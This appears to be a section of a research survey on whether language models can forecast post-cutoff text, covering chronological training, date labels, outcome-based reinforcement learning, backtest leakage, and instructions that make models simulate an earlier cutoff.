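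The view that models have no single belief fits the cases most easily. Gemini 3 Pro answered a question about 2026 correctly after reasoning that its sources were satire, and the coding tool and the website treated that year differently. However, the view would also have fit many other mixtures of acceptance and doubt, so the cases support it less than the close fit suggests. A careful person can also answer a question while doubting the sources, and the coding tool and the website may run different models.

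None of these conversations shows how the base version of Gemini 3 would continue a document from after its cutoff. With an open base model, researchers could take real newspaper pages from before and after the cutoff, prompt the model with the first half of each, sample many continuations, and count how many turn into satire, open fiction or ordinary news. If the pages were otherwise similar, a higher share of satire and fiction in continuations of the later pages would be direct evidence that the model processes those pages differently. If both groups produced ordinary news, researchers still couldn't tell whether the model was predicting authentic later text or imitating a forger.

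## Training models to predict later text

Hubinger and colleagues doubted that early-2023 models predicted the future by default, but they think it quite likely that developers can train models to do so. They propose putting the pre-training text in chronological order and attaching a truthful date and source to every document. Developers also fine-tune finished models on newer text, and several teams now reward models for forecasts that come true. The methods differ mainly in what they reward, which is often something easier than predicting later text.

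### Training in time order

A developer could sort a corpus by date and train a model on text from January 2015, then February 2015, and so on. The model would have trained only on older text before each new batch, so its loss on that batch before the update would measure how well it predicts later text. Predicting text from the month after the data ends would then be the same kind of task the model was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues compare this setup to the predictor in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which always predicts future camera frames from past ones.

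However, a model that predicts camera frames receives the earlier frames as input, so its errors train it to predict later frames from earlier ones. A language model trained in time order has the past only in its parameters. Training on February's text changes those parameters to make that text more probable, which mostly means storing what happened in February. Some general tendencies could persist from month to month, such as predicting that prices will rise. But the model can also keep its loss low by learning each month's news after it happens, without learning to predict the next month's.

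Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, found this second outcome using generated biographies of 25,000 invented people. Each biography had records from 2000 to 2024 that began with a phrase such as "In 2010". Birthdays stayed the same, while employers changed often. Models trained on the records in shuffled order could answer questions about any year, but models trained in time order could answer questions about the most recent records and quickly lost the ability to answer questions about earlier ones.

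The models trained in time order also made little use of the year in the prompt. Zhao and Zhu define the value of the year as the reduction in the lowest possible loss when a predictor may use it:

R = (lowest loss without the year) − (lowest loss with the year) = MI(value; year | person and attribute),

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In time order, R was close to zero over any short stretch of training, because neighbouring records of the same person usually name the same employer. In shuffled order, records from 2005 and 2020 can appear side by side, and only the year explains why they disagree. Chronological order can therefore weaken the date labels that Hubinger and colleagues also recommend. The result says less about forecasting, since the invented careers probably contained nothing from which a model could have predicted the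 next employer.

A model may keep some record of the order in which it saw its training data. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a single direction in a language model's activations encodes how recently the model learned a piece of information, and that this signal remained after long further training on shuffled data. This does not show that a model can use the signal to predict later text.

#### Making the past an input

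Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, trained a model to predict the next year's text from a summary of earlier years. They used abstracts of research papers on language processing, with 2003 to 2019 for training, 2020 for choosing settings and 2021 for the final test. The language model was GPT-2, and a second network raised or lowered each word's probability based on how the word's use had changed over the preceding years.

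| Model | Perplexity on 2021 abstracts |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on all earlier years | 22.76 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the last three years | 21.06 |
| With the previous year's word counts | 21.23 |
| With the trend in word counts | 20.20 |
| With the trend in how words are used, adjusted to the sentence | 19.81 |

The most informative comparison is between the third and fourth rows. Adding last year's word counts was no better than fine-tuning on recent abstracts, but extrapolating the counts helped. So at least part of the improvement came from predicting change, not just from being up to date. Human evaluators judged that half of the best model's outputs described a new method, compared with a quarter for GPT-2 fine-tuned on all earlier years. The test covers only one year ahead in one field, where vocabulary trends are unusually easy to follow.

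#### Short steps and long chains

Hubinger and colleagues object to their own proposal that the model only practises predicting a very short time ahead if the batches follow each other closely, and gets very few examples if the developer leaves large gaps. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for training on web text as it accumulates, has 114 monthly collections from May 2013 to July 2024. They provide 113 short steps between consecutive collections, but only eleven non-overlapping one-year steps.

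Their reply is that short steps can be chained. A model that reliably predicts the next month could generate that month, take it as given and then generate the month after. The errors of such a chain add up in a simple way. If x₁, …, x_T are the texts of T successive months, then

KL[ p(x₁ … x_T) ‖ q(x₁ … x_T) ] = Σ E[ KL( p(x_t | earlier months) ‖ q(x_t | earlier months) ) ],

where the sum runs over the months and E is the average over real histories. A chain from June 2026 to June 2029 accumulates 36 monthly errors, and one to June 2050 accumulates 288.

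Chaining can't correct an error that is tiny in any single month but grows over time. Suppose something grows by 1 percent a month and the model always predicts no change. Each monthly prediction is nearly right, but after 36 steps the true value is 43 percent higher than the predicted one. Training on short steps does little to teach a model slow trends, and if the model always predicts no change, chaining its predictions just reproduces the present. Training on a mixture of short and long gaps would help, although there would still be few long gaps to train on.

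Developers rarely train models in strict time order. *TiC-LM* found that models trained only on the newest month forgot much of the older web, so it mixed old text back in, a technique called replay. With replay and a suitable learning-rate schedule, its models nearly matched the perplexity of models retrained from scratch every two years, using 2.6 times less computation. Under replay, only part of each batch is newer than all the text the model has already seen. But each batch again mixes texts of different ages, which should make date labels useful.

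### Labels for date and source

In an online discussion of how future GPT models could help with research, one participant proposed starting every training document with its publication date, its author and whether it was a scientific publication. A user could then set the date to 2040 and ask for a paper. Almost all existing text that claims to be from 2040 is science fiction, but accurate labels would date a 1990 novel set in 2040 to 1990, so no fiction in the training data would be labeled 2040.

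Correct labels don't force the model to extrapolate, although the participant thought they would. No training document is labeled 2040, and the loss puts no weight on predictions for dates that never occur in training. But labels remove the main evidence that a document with a later date is fiction. They also give the model many examples of how text changes when the label moves forward by a year, a pattern it could continue past the cutoff.

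Hubinger and colleagues suggest a more flexible version. The developer inserts a tag at a random point in the document. The tag opens with a special marker and holds the document's web address and date in random order. This trains the model to infer the date from the text before the tag and to use the date when predicting the text after it.

Duderstadt and Helm describe the problem that random date placement addresses. A model that reads from left to right can't use a document's text to predict a date at the beginning, and it can't use a date that appears later to predict the words before it.

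Random tags would also let researchers measure the weight q(w | prompt) that a model puts on each possible written date w, which they otherwise have to infer from verb tenses or questions about authenticity. They could give the model a front page, add the marker that opens a tag, and read off the probability of each date. A user who wants the page continued as news from 2029 could fill in the tag with that date instead. But if different parts of a model rely on different dates, the rest of the text might not match the date in the tag.

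#### Why labels must be true

Hubinger and colleagues advise developers to commit in advance to labelling training data as truthfully as they can, and to make this commitment obvious to the model. Otherwise, the model could treat a later date as a deliberately false label.

Even a few misdated documents could do real damage. Suppose a billion documents include 1,000 that were written before the cutoff but mistakenly labeled with later dates. Those 1,000 would be the only examples of what follows a later label, and all of them would contain present-day text, so training would directly reward the altered present. A developer can easily delete every document labeled later than the last day of collection. A 2019 text labeled 2023 is harder to find, and it teaches the model that labels can be four years later than the writing.

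When web pages are labelled with the date they were collected, many pages under every label are much older than the label suggests. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) had to sort their training data this way for *TiMoE*. A model trained with such labels would correctly predict a good deal of old text after a prompt labelled 2029.

The advice covers only training. A prompt written in 2026 but labeled 2029 has a false label, which Hubinger and colleagues consider fine as long as false labels never appear in the training data. They reason that the model should then have learned about the procedure that produced its training data, in which labels are reliable. They concede that a model might instead learn to predict any stream of text that resembles its data, including prompts, in which case false labels in prompts could cause trouble too.

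#### What labels cost

Developers already use labels for other purposes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes putting labels for content type, language, domain and source before each training example, but does not mention a date label. Later in training, the developers stopped counting the loss on the labels. Doing the same with date labels would remove the penalty for giving probability to dates after the cutoff. The model would also stop learning to infer dates from text.

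Models can become dependent on the labels they are trained with. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models trained only on labelled documents did worse without the labels. The researchers therefore labelled documents with their web addresses for the first 90 percent of training and used plain documents for the rest. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a related problem using artificial languages. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden type of a text from a short unlabelled prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. If dates behave the same way, a model trained with date labels may be worse at guessing the age of a short text without one.

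### The effect of a year prefix on later news

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tested year labels on news from after the training period. They started from T5, a Google model that fills gaps in text, and trained it further on a million news articles per year from 2010 to 2018. The gaps replaced names and dates, so the model had to supply facts. About one training example in a thousand came from TempLAMA, a set of statements whose correct completion changes over time, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" followed by a gap.

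Dhingra and colleagues compared three ways of training on text from 2010–18. In the first, one model trained on all nine years without date labels. In the second, one model trained on the same text with a prefix such as "year: 2014". The third had nine separate models, one for each year, with the 2018 model used for all later dates. They tested the models on held-out articles from 2010–18 and on articles from 2019–20.

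| Arrangement | Perplexity, 2010–18 | Perplexity, 2019–20 | TempLAMA score, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 11.68 | 14.37 | 19.8 |
| Year prefix | 11.33 | 13.58 | 22.2 |
| Separate yearly models | 13.62 | 23.30 | 21.8 |

The prefix lowered perplexity by 5.5 percent on the later articles and 3.0 percent on the earlier ones. Both models still did worse on later news, and the prefix removed only about an eighth of the rise in loss between the two periods. The single-year models did badly on later news, probably because each was trained on far less text. The original T5 had also trained on web text gathered in April 2019, so the first months of the test period were not entirely new to any of the models.

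None of the models predicted the TempLAMA facts that changed after 2018. The year prefix helped because it let the model carry forward the facts that stayed the same. A model trained without year labels mixes answers from all nine years of its training data, whereas the prefix "year: 2019" led the labelled model to the latest ones. When prompted for the chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, the unlabelled model answered Janet Yellen, who was prominent for much of the training period, and the labelled model answered Jerome Powell, who had taken office in 2018.

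That could happen even if the model treated every later label as 2018. Two further tests suggest that it did not. Dhingra and colleagues took statements that the models had completed correctly for 2018 and changed the year to each one from 2019 to 2029. All the models became less confident in the old answer. The labelled model's confidence fell faster for facts that had changed during 2010–20 than for facts that had not.

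They also wrote 86 statements about future locations and measured the entropy of the model's answers, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when the model is certain of one answer and about 5.3 when the probability is spread evenly over 200 cities. They grouped the statements by whether the answer should change often (the host city of the NBA All-Star Game), rarely (the city where an athlete plays) or never (the location of the Space Needle). The labelled model's entropy rose fastest for the answers that change often. For the other two groups, including the answers that should never change, it stayed nearly flat until 2022 and then began to rise.

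The labelled model had therefore learned something about the rate of change, and applied it to years it had never seen as labels. Its predictions became less certain for later years, but no better at identifying what would happen instead. The late rise in entropy for the Space Needle suggests that the unfamiliarity of the labels also raises entropy.

Other designs make it harder to supply a later date. Duderstadt and Helm's model has one special token for each year from 1990 to 2019, so a user cannot ask it about 2030. All 30 tokens started from the same values, but training arranged them along a curve in almost perfect chronological order. Duderstadt and Helm conjecture that extending the curve would produce tokens for later years and allow forecasts.

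Their model also shows that a label can have little influence on a prediction. Its most likely name for the gap in "President [MASK] made a speech today" was Obama for every year from 1990 to 2019. They attribute this to the text that the underlying model had seen before the labels were added, or to an imbalance in the dated text. They could recover the right presidents by calculating how probable each year was given each name. The model had therefore learned which president belongs to which year, but the year in the prompt had too little effect to change the most likely name.

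The system by Faro and colleagues is stricter. It combines six models, each trained on two years of text, and leaves out any trained on text from after the date in the query. This keeps later knowledge out of questions about the past, but the system scores about 5.6 percent lower on general tests than a single model trained on all the text. For a date after the cutoff, the system uses all six models, and none of them has learned how one period leads to the next.

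### Models that end at a historical date

Researchers can train a model on text from before some past date and compare its predictions with later text, which they can't yet do for predictions about 2050. Such models now cover a wide range of dates. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* describes ChronoGPT, which was trained on text up to 1999 and then on one more year of text at a time through 2024, with a version saved for each year. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces similar models for Polish and lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, as a predecessor.

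The cutoff has to be in place from the start of training. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained a separate small model for each year from 2011 to 2022. For comparison, they further trained the 2022 model on a billion tokens of older data, a common way to make a model represent an earlier year. This weakened the model's knowledge of later events but did not remove it. They measured the perplexity of the names of 310 national leaders around the time each took office. Two years before the leaders came to power, their names were already much less surprising to the adapted models than to those trained from scratch. Adapted models for years before the pandemic also showed knowledge of the term "COVID-19".

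Most tests of historical models look for later text that leaked into the training data, and they can conflict with a test of foresight. Luo and colleagues built a set of 2,344 historical events to test their model's knowledge and check whether it stops at the 1913 cutoff. If a model gives a later event a high probability, we can't tell from that alone whether it made a good forecast or was trained on a stray modern footnote.

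Levine and colleagues want to use talkie, a model they trained on text from before 1931, to measure how forecasting improves with model size and worsens for events further past the cutoff. They also propose testing whether such models can come up with later inventions and ideas, including the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 work on computable numbers. So far they have run an easier test of whether models trained on old text can write Python, a modern programming language, after seeing a few examples in the prompt. The models solved only one-line problems and slight variations on the examples, and far fewer problems than matching models trained on the web did, but larger models did better. In one solution, talkie turned an encoding function into a decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that a model can make some use of a kind of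 text that did not exist before its cutoff when the prompt includes examples of it.

Style also makes it harder to judge a model's predictions from what it writes. In *Chronologic*, models trained only on historical text gave the best results when the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed answers, but commercial models did better when the task was to write an answer. A historical model might therefore make reasonable predictions about the decades after its cutoff and still write a clumsy newspaper page.

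Models trained only on historical text would be good for testing date labels over long periods. A team could train two models on text up to 1930, one with date labels and one without, and compare their loss on newspapers from 1931, 1940 and 1960. Testing the labelled model again with every newspaper labelled 1930 would show how much of any gain came from the later dates and how much from directing the model to the end of its training data.

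### Fine-tuning on newer text

Fine-tuning on newer data trains a model on text from after its old cutoff, so only the loss on the first new batch, before any update, tests the old model's predictions. After that, the model is learning the new period the same way it learned the old one.

One refresh also supports two conclusions. Suppose a model whose data ended in 2021 trains further on text from 2022. It could learn that its data runs to 2022, or that newer text keeps arriving. Both possibilities fit the 2022 text equally well and differ only in what they imply about 2023. An idealised reasoner that gave each a 2 percent chance beforehand would still consider them equally likely after the refresh. A second refresh, with text from 2023, would be evidence that newer text keeps arriving and that the data does not end in 2022. An actual model may draw neither conclusion, because training reinforces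 whatever lowers the loss on the new text.

Researchers could test whether a model learns to predict later text in general by updating it with new text once a year and recording its loss on the first batch of each update. If it does, the gap between its loss and that of a model already trained on that year's text should shrink from one update to the next. The raw losses would be misleading because they also depend on what kind of text is added. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), ChronoGPT's loss on a validation set kept falling as the researchers added years of data, but it fell most when they introduced web text with the 2013 data, which made the training data more diverse. A rise in the probability the model assigns to date tags later than its newest data would be stronger evidence.

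A model can learn a new fact quickly without having predicted it. In Zhao and Zhu's experiments, models trained in time order needed 27 to 58 percent fewer steps to learn a new fact than models trained in shuffled order. In the smallest pair without year labels, the time-ordered model took 51 steps to replace an old fact and the shuffled one took 88. The time-ordered model had started further from the new answer, since its gap between the old value and the new was 1.27 times as large, but it caught up because its first updates were much larger.

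Dhingra and colleagues found that a model forgets less when updated on new text if each training example is labelled with its year. They continued training on a mixture of 2019 articles and older ones. The model without labels got better on 2019 and worse on 2010–18, whatever the proportions. The labelled model got hardly any worse on the older years as long as no more than 60 percent of the examples were new. With an even mixture, 10,000 steps of further training made it as good as a labelled model retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps. The prefix "year: 2019" probably let the model store the new facts separately instead of overwriting the old ones.

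Newer web data also contains less new text than its dates suggest. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated several models with web collections from March 2024 to mid-2025, all gathered after the models' cutoffs. The researchers note that such collections contain some older text, unlike the data in most continual learning studies. If a collection is mostly older pages, it gives the model little practice with later text. Shifting the years in the fine-tuning data, as van Adrichem and colleagues did, avoids that shortage but doesn't teach the model what happened in those years.

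### Rewarding forecasts that come true

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, making those with higher rewards more likely. For forecasting, the developer asks a question such as whether a bill will pass by a certain date, restricts the model to information from before that date, and waits for the outcome or uses one already known. A common reward is based on the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores receive higher rewards, so the model does best on average by forecasting the true probability. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, for example, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.30.

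*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes the main difficulty as outcomes that are noisy and arrive late. A sound forecast of 70 percent still receives a poor reward the three times in ten that the event doesn't happen. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) still succeeded in using outcomes to train Qwen3-32B, an open Alibaba model. Training improved its Brier score by 27 percent and halved its calibration error, the typical gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The trained model outperformed a model of the same family with seven times as many parameters.

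In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search for its own evidence during training. They used more than 2,100 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket and removed search results published after each question's date. Calibration improved by 30 to 40 percent, and the average number of searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. The trained model, which uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, outperformed the four larger models in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5.

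Details of the training method can undo the advantage of a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026), another study of forecasting agents, cites a finding by Bereket and Leskovec that GRPO, a popular algorithm, can make models overconfident. GRPO draws several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the forecasts are all close to p and the true chance of the event is P. Without the division, the average update to the forecast is proportional to P − p, so the forecast stops moving when it is right. With the division, the update is the same size whether or not the event happens, so the average update is proportional to 2P − 1. If P is 0.7, the forecast keeps rising however high it already is. Leaving out the division removes the problem.

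#### Judgement or knowledge of what happened

Training on outcomes can improve forecasts in two ways. The model may get better at weighing evidence, or it may learn how events turned out, which helps with later questions about the same people and countries. A yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information, so the answers to 2,100 questions contain far less about the world than a day's newspapers. Afifi and colleagues also used each question only once, so the model could not benefit from memorising its answer. But a single result, such as who won an election, can answer many later questions.

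A better score may also reflect better calibration alone. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90 percent to events that happen 70 percent of the time. Its expected Brier score on them is 0.25. If it learns to assign 70 percent instead, the score falls to 0.21, an improvement of 16 percent, although the model is no better at telling which of the events will happen. Better calibration could explain part of the gain that Turtel and colleagues report. It is a real but modest improvement in judgement, and a model can achieve it without any idea of how the world will change.

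The basic safeguard is to test a model on questions that opened after it last received any information about events. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, applies such a rule to each pair of model and question, because models have different cutoffs. For a model trained on outcomes, the relevant date is that of the latest outcome used as a reward, which may be long after pre-training ended.

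Even testing on later questions doesn't fully separate the two explanations, since knowing what happened in June helps predict July. That knowledge should help less as the questions move further from the training period, while the benefit of better judgement should last longer. Another useful control would be to train a second copy of the model on news from the same months without rewarding it for forecasting. If this copy improved as much on later questions, knowledge would be the more likely explanation.

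A model's written reasoning is poor evidence of whether it predicted an outcome or remembered it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models that had memorised an outcome produced sensible-looking arguments for it, and recommends comparing performance before and after the cutoff instead of checking the reasoning.

*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) used the difference between two models' cutoffs to test whether memory explained Claude's advantage over GPT-5.5 in forecasting the completion of late-stage cancer trials. Both models forecast 93 trials that were settled after GPT-5.5's cutoff but before Claude's, and 43 that were settled after both. If Claude's lead came from memory, it should have been larger on the 93, but it was 0.010 on those and 0.237 on the other 43. With so few trials, the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is the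 opposite of what memory would produce. The same comparison would work for two copies of one model whose training rewards ended at different dates.

This kind of training rewards the model for the probability it gives at the end of an answer, not for continuing a document as someone would write it at the later date. A model could forecast very well when asked for a percentage and still write a newspaper front page dated June 2029 about the politicians of 2026.

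## Getting forecasts from a model and testing them

Suppose a user has a model with a data cutoff of June 2026 and wants to know whether, by June 2029, regulators will have approved a drug that reverses Alzheimer's disease. The user can ask the model for a probability, or have it write many newspaper pages dated June 2029 and count how many report the approval. If the model was trained on date labels, the user can also compare the probabilities it assigns to a headline about the approval under different dates. Only the second and third methods need the model to treat its output as authentic text from 2029.

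### Three ways to get a forecast

When a user asks for a probability, both the question and the answer can be written in the present. People in 2026 write many forecasts about 2029, so even a model with a strict time bound can produce one. But a base model continues the text as its likely author would. If most commentators would say 10 percent, the model may write 10 percent even though the information it has learned supports 30. Training on outcomes reduces this problem. A model may also repeat a forecast from its training data. Paleka and colleagues cite a question on the prediction site Manifold about whether AI would win at least bronze at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023.

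Besides giving the user a number, the sampled pages describe how the approval came about and what else changed. But the share of pages that report the event equals the model's forecast only if the model writes them as authentic later text. The prompt also has to start a text that would probably mention the event if it had happened. If regulators approved the drug in 2028, most front pages from June 2029 wouldn't mention it, so an article on how doctors treat Alzheimer's disease would be a better start than an empty front page.

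The third method comes from the online discussion in which a participant proposed date labels. The user takes a headline such as "France enters war!", labels it as *New York Times* text from 2040, and reads off its probability. That probability is roughly a product of two factors:

q(headline | date) = P(the event is news on that date) × P(the paper prints this exact headline | the event is news).

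The second factor is tiny and unknown. If the headline has a probability of two in a billion under the label 2030 and six in a billion under 2040, the model gives such news three times the probability in 2040, provided that headline style stays the same, but the user still can't tell whether the chance of war is 1 percent or 30 percent. A pair of competing headlines solves this problem for some events. On the day after an election, a newspaper has to name a winner. If the headline for one candidate has a probability of six in ten million and an equally natural headline for the other has four in ten million, the forecast for the first candidate is 60 percent. This doesn't work for a war, because newspapers rarely report that one hasn't started.

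The method requires the model to regard the *New York Times* as fairly accurate and to treat the label 2040 as a true date. According to the proposal, only the first is needed. But if the model treats later-dated text as fiction, the headline's probability reflects how often France goes to war in fiction.

The same participant suggested a way to measure the effect of publishing a document. The user has the model write a textbook on the design of fusion plants, labels it with the present date, trains the model on it for one small step, and checks whether the war headline for 2040 has become more probable. The result would mix the effects of the textbook with what its existence implies about fusion research. If such a textbook appears in 2026, the research was probably further along than anyone knew, and that could change the forecast even if nobody reads the book. The training step may also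 shift unrelated predictions, so the user would need to compare it with a step of the same size on another textbook.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the open problems for AI forecasters. These forecasts raise a similar difficulty, because the victory would also be a sign of the economic conditions that helped cause it.

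### How fiction and the present distort a sampled forecast

An invented example shows how large the error from sampling can be. Suppose the model's real forecast for the approval is 30 percent. Fiction about 2029 would report the approval 80 percent of the time, because a cure makes a good story. A counterfactual present would report it 2 percent of the time, because hardly anything has changed since 2026. If w is the weight on authentic later text, f the real forecast and g the rate at which the other text reports the event, the sampled rate is

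s = w × f + (1 − w) × g.

With a weight of 0.2, the sampled rate is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 80 = 70 percent if the rest is fiction, and 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6 percent if the rest is the counterfactual present.

| Weight on authentic later text | Sampled rate if the rest is fiction | Sampled rate if the rest is the counterfactual present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 16% |
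| 0.9 | 35% | 27.2% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

The error is (1 − w) × (g − f), so it can be positive or negative, and it shrinks as the weight on authentic text grows. Drawing more samples does not reduce it. If fiction makes up 36 percent of the other text and the counterfactual present the remaining 64 percent, the two errors cancel and the sampled rate is about 30 percent whatever the weight on authentic text. A sampled forecast can therefore be right even if the model wrote no authentic later text.

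Fiction distorts sampled forecasts most for rare events. If the real forecast is 1 percent and the event happens 80 percent of the time in fiction, a weight of 0.9 on the real forecast still gives a sampled rate of 8.9 percent, almost nine times too high.

Solving the formula for f works badly when the weight on authentic text is low. With a weight of 0.2, an error of five percentage points in the estimate of g changes the estimate of f by 20 points. Discarding samples that are obviously fiction helps a little, but it leaves the fictional pages that look like ordinary news. If the user removes half of the fictional pages in the example, the weight on authentic text rises from 0.2 to one third, and the sampled rate falls from 70 to 63 percent.

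Comparing headlines under date labels has the same problem, because a headline's probability is also a weighted sum of its probability in authentic text and its probability in other text. Asking the model directly for a probability avoids this problem, which is one reason researchers do so in nearly all published tests of forecasting.

### Backtests

The cleanest test is to ask a model about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes. This can take years (until 2029 for the Alzheimer's question), so researchers often backtest on past events instead.

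A backtest is valid only if the model does not know the outcomes, and a developer's stated cutoff does not guarantee that. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model's parameters cannot contain information from after its release date. But a developer can still supply later facts in the system prompt. The prompt for one version of Claude with a cutoff of November 2024 reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

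The choice of questions can also give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues compare a backtest to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be known until 2040. If someone in 2025 tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, since her hundredth birthday would have been in 2026. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset and 10 percent in another had this flaw. The remedy is to use only questions that would have been settled by the time of the test, whatever the answer.

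Questions written from later news reports are worse, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Simple classifiers with little ability to forecast scored over 80 percent on that dataset's yes-or-no questions.

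Search tools can leak information about later events even when they return only old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. The search engine's ranking probably reflected what people came to care about after that date.

A high score can also be due to luck. Many political questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. A model that put all its probability on one candidate in 2023 would have had a roughly even chance of topping the benchmark, even though its strategy was much worse than splitting the probability to reflect its uncertainty.

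### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Recent models have few usable questions from after their cutoffs, so some researchers instruct a model to forget. They tell it to answer as if its knowledge ended in, say, 2018, and then ask about 2020. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether three models could do this with three sets of questions:

- 675 questions about facts, such as who the US president is, where the right answer depends on the date.
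- 303 questions about words, such as "TikTok", which in 2010 meant an imitation of a clock's ticking.
- 689 questions about the consequences of later events. With a cutoff of 2018, for example, a model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020 and not in 2021, because it should not know about the pandemic.

For the facts and the consequences, the models chose between two answers, and the instruction succeeded if it made the model switch. For the words, it succeeded if the model's definition moved closer to the older meaning. On average the instruction worked for 82.5 percent of the facts and 70.0 percent of the words, but only 19.2 percent of the consequences. The figure for consequences is the relevant one for backtests, because a forecast nearly always depends on events that the question does not name.

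Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, did much better on consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in about 71 percent of cases and OpenAI's o3 in about 51 percent. But Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success rate on these questions from 50.5 to 25.1 percent. They suggest that free reasoning brings up the later facts that the model should ignore.

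Their own method has the model state its pretended cutoff and then recall relevant facts, each with its year, before it answers. This raised GPT-4o's success rate to 66.4 percent, and two other models also improved. But the scores depend a lot on which questions are used. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer in 14.4 percent of cases in the test by Gao and colleagues and in 56.7 percent in the test by Asai and colleagues, who kept only questions that all their models could answer without a pretended cutoff.

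Asai and colleagues also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 900 historical events from the thirteenth century onwards had occurred, with pretended cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The basic instruction worked in 67 percent of cases when the cutoff was the year of the event and in 75 percent when it was nine years earlier. With the two extra steps, the instruction worked in 89 to 91 percent of cases, whatever the gap between cutoff and event. But the right answer was always "no", so a prompt that just made the model answer "no" more often would also have scored well.

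#### Forecasts with a pretended cutoff

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested the instruction on forecasting. Nine models answered 477 questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Some had settled before every model's cutoff and the rest after. The researchers told the models to use no information from after 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48 percent of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91 percent for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars fill so much of the training data.

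In their predictions from the first two weeks of each question, human forecasters on Metaculus had Brier scores of 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, so the later questions were not simply harder. Questions about the last quarter of 2024 provided another check, because they fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two models were about equally good on questions that were new to both.

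Reasoning models had a larger remaining gap than the others when they gave a forecast directly, 0.086 against 0.064. This need not contradict the result for DeepSeek-R1 on the Olympics-style questions, because the tests measure different things. A model can switch to the expected answer when a question has an obvious one, while its knowledge of the outcome can still move a probability from 40 to 20 percent.

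Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for later information in a model's answers that no forecaster could have predicted by skill. They gave Llama 2 the openings of 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for each company's risks in 2020, telling it to consider only information available at the time of the call. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist yet, appeared in 6.8 percent of the answers, compared with 12.2 percent without that instruction. The answers for 2020 also mentioned a pandemic or disease outbreak 3.6 times as often as answers about 2019 based on calls from 2018.

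They also gave the base version of the model short biographies of the two leading candidates in 732 elections to the US House of Representatives. It picked the winner 70 to 80 percent of the time even when the margin was between 0.5 and 2 percent. Races that close should be nearly impossible to predict from a biography, so the model was probably remembering the results.

#### The same numbers under a false date

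This problem particularly concerns economists because they want to test models on decades of past data. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised a check that does not need the true outcome. They give a model the current US interest rate, economic growth and inflation, and ask it to forecast one of the three a year later without using any knowledge from the last three years. In a second prompt, they give the same numbers but date them to early 2030. If the model follows the instruction, it can use only the numbers and general economic knowledge in both cases, so its forecasts should be the same.

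Eliseev and Seleznev did this with Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, drawing 100 forecasts under each date. All three models failed for all three variables, and the differences were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. For example, the figures from November 2008 showed growth of 0.8 percent and inflation of 3.7 percent. Under the true date, the models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession and forecast low values, whereas under the date 2030 they put more emphasis on the risk of inflation. DeepSeek's explanations for 2008 often seemed to rest on the numbers alone, and only the comparison with 2030 gave reason to doubt them.

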